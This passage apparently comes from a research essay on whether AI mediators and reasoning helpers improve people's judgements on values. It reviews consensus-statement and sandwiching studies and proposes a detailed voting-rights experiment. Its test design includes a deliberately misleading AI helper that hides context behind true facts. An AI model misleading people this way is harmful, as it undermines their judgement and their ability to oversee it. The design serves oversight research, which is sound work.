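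Groups whose statements leaned further toward one side did not move significantly further toward that side. This was true of the majority's side in the main experiments (P = 0.37) and of the side that agreed with the proposal in the virtual citizens' assembly (P = 0.152). A P value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Tessler and colleagues conclude that bias in the AI did not cause the shifts, which suggests to them that deliberation "genuinely aided the emergence of shared perspectives".

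The check is good evidence against a strong, simple slant effect. If people had just followed the lean of what they read, the groups with the most lopsided statements should have moved the most. The check cannot rule out a weaker effect. In the assembly, the estimated link was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so the data are compatible with anything from slightly below zero to about 0.25. The measure is also imprecise. Scores for participants' own paragraphs explained only 41% of the variation in their ratings, and this kind of error tends to make a real link look weaker.

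Because the check compares groups with one another, it would also miss an influence that was the same in every group. If every statement about prisons included the same appealing argument for locking up fewer people, all the groups might move in that direction, and differences in slant would not explain the shift. The score measures only which side a text is on, so it would not show how convincing the argument was.

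Conformity can also change opinions when the statements pass the check for slant. Suppose the five people in Frank's group rate lowering the voting age to 16 at 2, 3, 5, 6 and 6, and Frank's rating is the 3. The median is 5, so the machine's statements have no slant if half fall just above 5 and half just below. Frank may still move from 3 to 5 because he wants to be closer to the others, and the majority then grows from three people to four without any bias in the text. A balanced and well-written compromise could also move him to 5, even if he didn't care about the group's approval.

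### The explanations that remain

The comparison groups whose members read one another's opinions without a group statement did not converge, so knowing what the others think is not enough to move people. But this doesn't rule out social pressure. Asch found that people conform less when they have an ally, and in the comparison groups someone in a minority of two could see that they had one. A group statement merges everyone's paragraphs into a single group opinion, which could create more pressure than five separate views. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the same text was written by a single stranger.

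The mediated groups also wrote criticisms, while people who only read and rated opinions did not. Writing a criticism might make someone think harder, so the difference in their results could come from the statement, the extra writing or both. But rounds with a human mediator had no criticism stage either, and views converged by a similar amount when the human's statement won, which makes the extra writing a less likely explanation.

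But those were the rounds in which participants preferred the human's text to the machine's, so the result doesn't show whether any sufficiently well-written compromise would have the same effect. A better test would present the same statement's content in clumsy prose.

There is much less evidence on whether new reasons and facts change people's opinions, although these causes matter most for amplification. Tessler and colleagues did not report a test of what participants knew before and after. They have published their data, so other researchers could look for participants whose criticism mentions a reason that was in the draft but not in their own first paragraph. If those participants changed their opinions more than others did, that would suggest that reasons played a part, although people already inclined to change their opinions might also be more willing to repeat the draft's arguments.

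It is hard to rule out that participants changed their opinions to please the researchers, because people who rank statements of common ground for an hour can probably guess that the researchers hope for agreement. People who only rated one another's opinions had less reason to guess this. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that the wish to please is seldom a serious problem in online experiments, and their own results support this. Participants believed a conspiracy more after most models argued for it, but were hardly more willing to post in its favour. If they had only been trying to please the researchers, both answers should have changed. This is reassuring about online experiments in general, but participants may guess what the researchers hope for more easily in a study about finding agreement than in one about conspiracy theories.

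The AI reflector experiment rules out more of these causes. Some of the chatbot's users changed their ratings before the group discussion, when they had no group position to conform to and no compromise text to follow. The chatbot also had instructions not to argue for a side. People who wrote alone received much the same hints about what the researchers hoped for, but fewer of them changed their ratings. Li and colleagues limited the first survey to a single question about people's position so that it would not prompt them to reflect. The chatbot's follow-up questions, and the considerations it sometimes raised, are therefore the most likely cause of the additional early changes.

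## What an amplification experiment on values would require

Li and colleagues' experiment could not show whether the people who revised their views after talking to the AI reflector ended up with better ones. To find out, researchers would have to give some people help with reasoning and others a group statement, then score their answers to questions that have no answer key. Nobody appears to have done this. The design below is a proposal that combines parts of several earlier studies, and their researchers might combine them differently.

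### Starting with people in every role

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell propose testing debate without any AI, with two people as debaters and a third as judge. In 2019, AI systems could not hold a real debate in ordinary language. They can now, but a pilot with human helpers would still be useful because it would let researchers fix a bad procedure before building a model around it.

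Irving and Askell's informal trials show the kinds of problems a pilot can reveal. In one debate about theoretical computer science, the judge believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed. In a second debate, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them picked the honest debater. Irving and Askell also warn that people may lie badly for lack of practice, so honesty could win for reasons that would not apply to an AI system. The main experiment should therefore use AI helpers, especially for any role that involves misleading people.

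Irving and Askell list the features of a good test question. Among other things, the experimenters know the true answer, a false answer is plausible, the debaters know more than the judge, and the judge can check some of the facts. Ideally, the question also touches on a known bias. A question of value can have all of these features except a known true answer.

They suggest a way around part of that problem. In a well-known study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to employers and varied whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. The name affected how many employers replied. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a reply, but most people agree that the name should not matter. If debate made a judge's decisions depend less on the name, it would have improved them.

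Researchers could do the same with voting rights by describing a 17-year-old who wants to vote and changing only which party she supports. Most people would be embarrassed to find that her party affected their answer. Experts can also rule out answers without knowing the right one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses this idea to estimate how well AI systems perform. An expert on elections cannot settle whether 16-year-olds should vote, but can reject any argument that depends on the claim that no country allows it.

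### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching in 2021. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. The design uses a model with more knowledge of a task than a group of non-experts, but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who judge the result only at the end. If the non-experts fail, the researchers change the method and try again. They aim to find a method that works the first time, so that people can eventually use it on tasks where no expert exists.

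Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant before answering multiple-choice questions. The known answers to these questions took the place of the experts.

| Questions | People alone | Best result from the model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised exams | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| A long story, with five minutes to answer | 49% | 67% | 77% |

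These results come from only eight people. The researchers excluded two others who did better alone than the model did, since a sandwiching experiment needs participants who know less than the model. They also told participants the right answer after each question, which nobody could do with a question of value. Participants said the model helped more with facts than with interpretation, such as working out a story's message, which is a reason for caution about using the design on values.

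Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the exam data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The gains may have come simply from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise taking the model's word for it. In a new experiment, they gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, chosen so that few participants would know the answers. Accuracy rose from about 55% to 71% after people talked to the model, but the model alone scored 75%, so on average people would have done better by copying its answers.

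An experiment on values needs a check for this kind of deference. Researchers should record the model's own answer in advance and count how many participants adopt it. If participants who start with opposing views all adopt the model's answer, the experiment may have measured the model's opinion.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) comes closer to questions of value. In it, non-expert users guide a model that writes requirements for a software product. The users cannot fully put into words what they want, as is often true of people's values. The paper measures success by how close their results come to those of expert supervision. An expert may write better requirements, but only the user can say whether the product is the one they wanted.

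A sandwiching experiment on values would need someone to serve as the expert. A political scientist knows more than most people about turnout among young voters, but not about how much another person cares about fairness. The best available substitute is the same person with much more time, information and exposure to opposing arguments. Irving and Askell propose a similar comparison, checking judges against people who have had longer to think. The lower layer would be a person's quick answer, and the upper layer would be that person's answer after many hours. The help would succeed if it brought the quick answer closer to the slow one.

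### The design

The questions would all concern who should be allowed to vote. The main question would be whether to lower the voting age to 16, accompanied by about 40 short cases on people such as foreign residents, prisoners and citizens who have lived abroad for 30 years. Researchers should repeat the experiment on at least one unrelated topic, because a method that works for voting rights could fail for medical ethics.

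Participants work in groups of five. Before anyone writes anything, the researchers randomly choose one member of each group as the overseer. Only the overseer goes through the expensive follow-up. Choosing the overseer in advance prevents the researchers from claiming success based on whichever member happened to improve.

Each member also receives one true, relevant fact that the others don't have. For example, one learns that Austria lets 16-year-olds vote, and another learns what happened to turnout there. The researchers can then see whether these facts spread through the group.

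The researchers then assign each group to one of four arms.

| | No group statement | Group statement |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo helper | Neither | Statement only |
| Reasoning helper | Helper only | Both |

The reasoning helper is an AI system that talks with each member for 20 minutes. It asks what they think and why, helps them divide the question into parts, answers factual questions with sources, and presents the best case for each side. The placebo helper is the same model and talks for just as long, but only about the wording of the member's paragraph. Unlike an unrelated video, this controls for the effect of talking with a fluent, attentive AI for 20 minutes.

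Groups that get a machine-written statement follow the procedure of Tessler and colleagues, with one round of criticism. In the other groups, members read one another's paragraphs and write criticisms of them. Everyone therefore sees the same kind of information and does a similar amount of writing, but only some groups get a statement to agree on.

The experiment runs for three rounds, a week apart, with a harder question each time. The second question might be to write a rule that covers both teenagers and foreign residents, and the third to write a complete law on who may vote. Between rounds, in the distillation step, the researchers train a copy of the model on the overseer's answers and reasons. In the next round, she can ask the copy how she would judge the easier cases while she works on the harder question.

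Half of the overseers with a reasoning helper would get this updated copy, and the others would keep the original throughout. If both halves improved equally, the gain would have come from practice rather than distillation.

Distillation could easily add nothing. Recchia and colleagues offered a £6 bonus to anyone whose way of questioning the model, when the model imitated it, raised the model's accuracy on 72 new questions by at least ten percentage points. Nobody earned the bonus, though one person came close, with the model reaching 84.9% accuracy compared with its usual 75%. This was a weak test of distillation because the model only read an example of each person's questioning and had no further training.

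A copy might also judge better than the overseer it imitates. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims, language models that imitated particular judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Greater accuracy is welcome on questions of fact, but when a copy disagrees with the overseer on a question of value, it may have reasoned better than she did or misunderstood her. She should review a sample of these disagreements without knowing which answer was hers.

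At the end, every overseer meets a deliberately misleading helper, which argues for a side the researchers chose at random. Consultancy trials already include such a helper whenever the adviser has to defend the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that when people played the adviser, judges made many of their mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. The misleading helper should do the same by presenting true facts and leaving out their context. Afterwards, the researchers tell participants what the helper did and supply what it left out.

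### One participant's path

Suppose Grace is drawn by lot, and her group is in the arm with both kinds of help. On the first day, she rates votes at 16 as 3 out of 7, says how confident she is, and writes in her paragraph that 16-year-olds don't know enough about politics. The researchers need to know her confidence because Carro and colleagues found that judges who began with less confidence gained more from debate.

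The reasoning helper asks how much a voter needs to know, and Grace says a voter should be able to tell the main parties apart. The helper asks whether adults who can't do that should lose the vote, and she says no. It points out that she seems to be applying the test to only one age group. After thinking about this, she decides that her worry is pressure from parents and teachers, which she had not written down. She asks for evidence, and the helper gives her two studies that disagree.

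The first statement from Grace's group leaves out pressure, so she raises it in her criticism. The revised statement includes a proposal that schools keep party campaigning out of lessons. Grace ranks this statement first. She now gives votes at 16 a rating of 4 and answers 30 of the short cases, explaining each answer in a sentence. The researchers train her copy of the model on these and keep the other ten cases to test it.

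She returns for the second and third rounds. Six weeks after the first day, she answers the original questions again, in a new order and without AI. An interviewer then asks her to defend her view on the voting age. The following weekend, she spends eight hours on that question. She reads evidence that both sides have approved, questions two experts who disagree, talks to several 16-year-olds, and gives a final judgement.

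In the last session, she discusses two other questions she answered on the first day. One helper gives her a sound argument about whether prisoners should vote, and another misleads her about whether citizens abroad should. The researchers avoid the voting age in this session so that the misleading helper cannot affect her judgement on it.

### Scoring answers without an answer key

Stability is the easiest thing to measure. The researchers count how many of Grace's answers changed after six weeks. They need a comparison, because people's moral answers change anyway. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the order of the patients and their details. People changed their answers about controversial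 pairs 10 to 18% of the time on average. In the larger of the paper's two studies, they changed their answers about clear-cut pairs about 1% of the time.

If the reasoning helper made answers to hard questions more stable than the placebo did, people might have found a firmer basis for their answers. But stable answers can also be wrong. Someone who grew up with a prejudice may give the same answer every week, and a helper that made her more dogmatic would raise her stability score. Boerstler and colleagues also found that people changed their answers more on comparisons they found difficult, so some changes may happen just because a person sees how close the options are.

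A good judgement also shouldn't depend on which side's arguments come first. The researchers can show half the participants in each arm the arguments for votes at 16 first, and the other half the arguments against first. If the average rating in the placebo arms is 4.6 in one order and 4.0 in the other, and the difference with the reasoning helper is only 0.2 points instead of 0.6, the helper has made people's ratings less dependent on order. But order also wouldn't affect someone who ignored every argument.

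The eight-hour judgement gives the most direct test. The researchers measure how far Grace's first-day rating, made after help, is from her rating after the long weekend. If the first-day ratings of overseers who had the reasoning helper are closer to their own later judgements than those of overseers without it, the helper has provided some of the benefit of the extra time.

The extra time has to be substantial. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) collected about 25,000 fast, medium and slow judgements from more than 800 people. For claims by politicians, people answered within 30 seconds and could then revise their answer over further periods of 90 seconds and six minutes, using a search engine. The slow judgements were more accurate, but by less than the researchers had expected. Judgements made with only a few extra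 minutes would therefore be a poor upper layer for a sandwiching experiment.

More time may also change people's answers without improving them. According to *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), people who have to wait before deciding whether someone broke a rule follow its wording more closely. Earlier research suggests that the delay lets them suppress an immediate moral response, which might have been the better guide. A helper could also give Grace a mistaken idea that she never gives up, and her early and late judgements would then agree because both contain the same mistake.

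The interview tests whether Grace can defend her view unaided. The interviewer raises three objections. Raters who don't know which arm she was in then score her replies on whether she can state the best opposing argument, apply her principle to a new case and say what would change her mind. Someone who had only borrowed the helper's conclusion should struggle. But this measure favours articulate people, and clever people can defend bad views well. Random assignment should spread articulate people evenly across the arms, but the helper could still teach people to argue better without improving their thinking. The raters' own values could also affect their scores, so the panel needs people from both sides of the question.

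Resistance to the misleading helper is hard to interpret alone, because a stubborn person would resist a good argument as well. That is why Grace also meets a helper with a sound argument. The useful quantity is the difference:

Discrimination = movement towards the sound argument − movement towards the misleading one

A stubborn person who moved 0.1 points on the seven-point scale in both sessions would score zero, and so would a gullible person who moved 1.5 points in both. If Grace moved 0.8 points for the sound argument and 0.2 for the misleading one, she would score 0.6. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) use a related idea in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* to score methods such as debate by how much each method favours telling the truth over deceiving.

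The weakness here is that somebody has to decide which arguments are sound. The researchers can reduce this problem by using arguments whose flaws are factual or logical and keeping only those that reviewers on both sides classify the same way. But they would then learn little about how people respond to arguments whose flaws only one side can see.

The researchers should choose their main measure before they start. With five separate measures and the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Agreement with the eight-hour judgement is the best choice, because the person herself sets the standard. A method should count as amplification only if it raises this agreement without lowering discrimination, since a persuasive helper could raise agreement by planting ideas that last.

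### How many people the experiment needs

A standard formula gives the number of units for each of two arms:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is Cohen's d. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d if it exists. The numerator is 15.68. For d = 0.3, n is 15.68 / 0.09, or about 175. Halving d to 0.15 quadruples n to 15.68 / 0.0225, or about 700.

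Both values are realistic. Li and colleagues found an effect of 0.31 on the quality of group discussions, but only 0.15 to 0.17 on individuals' ratings of how much they empathized with their opponents and understood them. If the share of people who change their answer to a question fell from 15% to 10%, that would also be an effect of about 0.15.

The group has to be the unit wherever people affect one another. Five people who rank the same statement do not give five independent results, because one badly written draft could influence them all. In this experiment, members read one another's paragraphs in every arm, so the group is the unit throughout.

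| Effect to detect | Groups per arm | Groups in four arms | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.3 | 175 | 700 | 3,500 |
| d = 0.15 | 700 | 2,800 | 14,000 |

The larger version would be expensive, but only the 2,800 overseers would need the long weekend. Researchers could save more by following all five members of each group on the cheap measures, such as stability. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between groups, five members provide as much information as about 3.6 independent people. They would then need only about 196 groups per arm to detect an effect of 0.15 on those measures.

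The two-by-two layout also lets the researchers test the reasoning helper by comparing both arms that had it with both arms that didn't, which halves the number of groups they need in each arm. Testing whether a group statement works better after individual help is much harder, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own error. That test needs about 350 groups per arm for an effect of 0.3 and 1,400 for 0.15. Advocates of individual reflection care most about this result, so a small experiment could leave their main claim untested.

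These numbers hold only if everyone finishes. If one overseer in five drops out before the final session, the researchers need to start with 219 groups per arm to end with 175. They should also check whether more people drop out of some arms than others, because the people who remain might be the ones the helper suited.

### Which results would favour which position

In the table, "better" means closer to the overseer's eight-hour judgement, with no loss of discrimination.

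| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| People like the group statements, but overseers with only a statement judge no better than those with neither | Consensus-finding systems only aggregate |
| Overseers with only a statement judge better, and know facts that only other members started with | AI mediation extends a group's deliberation |
| Overseers with only the reasoning helper judge better, and those with only a statement don't | Improvement comes from individual reflection |
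| The statement helps much more after the reasoning helper than after the placebo | Individual reflection should come first, and mediation can then build on it |
| Both kinds of help work, and their effects simply add up | Mediation and reflection each contribute, and their order may not matter |
| No arm does better than the placebo helper alone | None of the three positions has found a way to amplify judgement |
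| Overseers with the updated copy pull further ahead in each round | Iterated amplification can work on values |

The first and sixth rows depend on finding no difference, which is weak evidence if the experiment is small. The researchers should claim no difference only if their data rule out an effect large enough to matter, and should decide in advance how large that is.

The experiment could produce mixed results. Group statements might make people's answers more stable but leave them more open to the misleading helper, which would suggest that they had become attached to a text without understanding the reasons for it. The reasoning helper might also bring people closer to their own later judgements while driving the group further apart. That would count as successful amplification, but a citizens' assembly that has to reach a decision might not want it.

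### If questions of value cannot be divided

The reasoning helper encourages people to split a question into parts, and some values may be lost when they do. Askell gave an example of how decomposition could work in a 2018 talk. "What do humans want?" is too big to answer, but anyone can say whether it is better to save someone 20 minutes or ten. The small answers are hard to put back together, though. Knowing that 20 minutes is better than ten doesn't settle whether to save one person 20 minutes or three people ten minutes each. Ought's trial with film reviews had a related problem, as some of the support for a claim was lost in the decomposition.

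This is a serious objection to one kind of help, and the experiment can test it. Half of the reasoning helpers could divide the question into parts, and the other half could discuss it as a whole. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) similarly compares raters who work alone, raters who see an AI system's two most likely answers, and raters who can hand over parts of the task. If only whole-question discussion helped, iterated amplification would be a poor method for values, but debate and the AI reflector might still work.

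A failed decomposition can also be useful. Suppose Grace's answers to the parts all support votes at 16, but she still feels sure that it would be wrong. Either she has left out a consideration or her feeling is less well founded than she thought. Looking for the cause is part of reaching reflective equilibrium. The helper should therefore never infer her conclusion from her answers to the parts, and the researchers should record how often people reject what their own partial answers imply.

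Irving and Askell don't expect any method to work for every question. They suggest finding out which questions people judge badly and preventing AI systems from pretending to answer them. An experiment showing that decomposition works for voting rights but not for, say, the treatment of animals would help identify those questions.

### If the measures assume what good reflection is

Every measure in the design depends on some view of what it means to think well, and no experiment can avoid this because scoring requires a standard. Measuring stability makes sense if good values are settled, the interview if a person should be able to give reasons, and the long weekend if more time helps. Someone who thinks moral insight comes suddenly, or from living among people who depend on you, could reject all three.

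Irving and Askell acknowledge that any scheme for aligning AI is also a proposed definition of what being aligned means. They add that debate doesn't require people to have a consistent set of values, since a conversation can persuade someone who relies on intuition and emotion, and that it may be enough to know that one method is reliably better than another. The two-by-two comparison needs only this weaker result, although "better" still depends on the measures used.

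Letting participants choose how they are scored can reduce the problem. On the first day, the researchers could ask Grace which of the five measures she would take as signs that she had thought well, and how much each should count, then score her by those weights. They would also publish the five results separately so that readers with a different theory could draw their own conclusions. The choice of theory would matter little if the reasoning helper won under nearly everyone's weights, but the dispute about reflection would remain open if it won only among people who valued stability.

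Grace might change her mind about the weights, too. After eight hours on the question, she could decide that being able to argue for a view matters less than she had thought. The researchers should ask her for the weights again at the end and report the scores under both sets. If the scores differ, the researchers have no neutral way to say whether her earlier or later weights were right.
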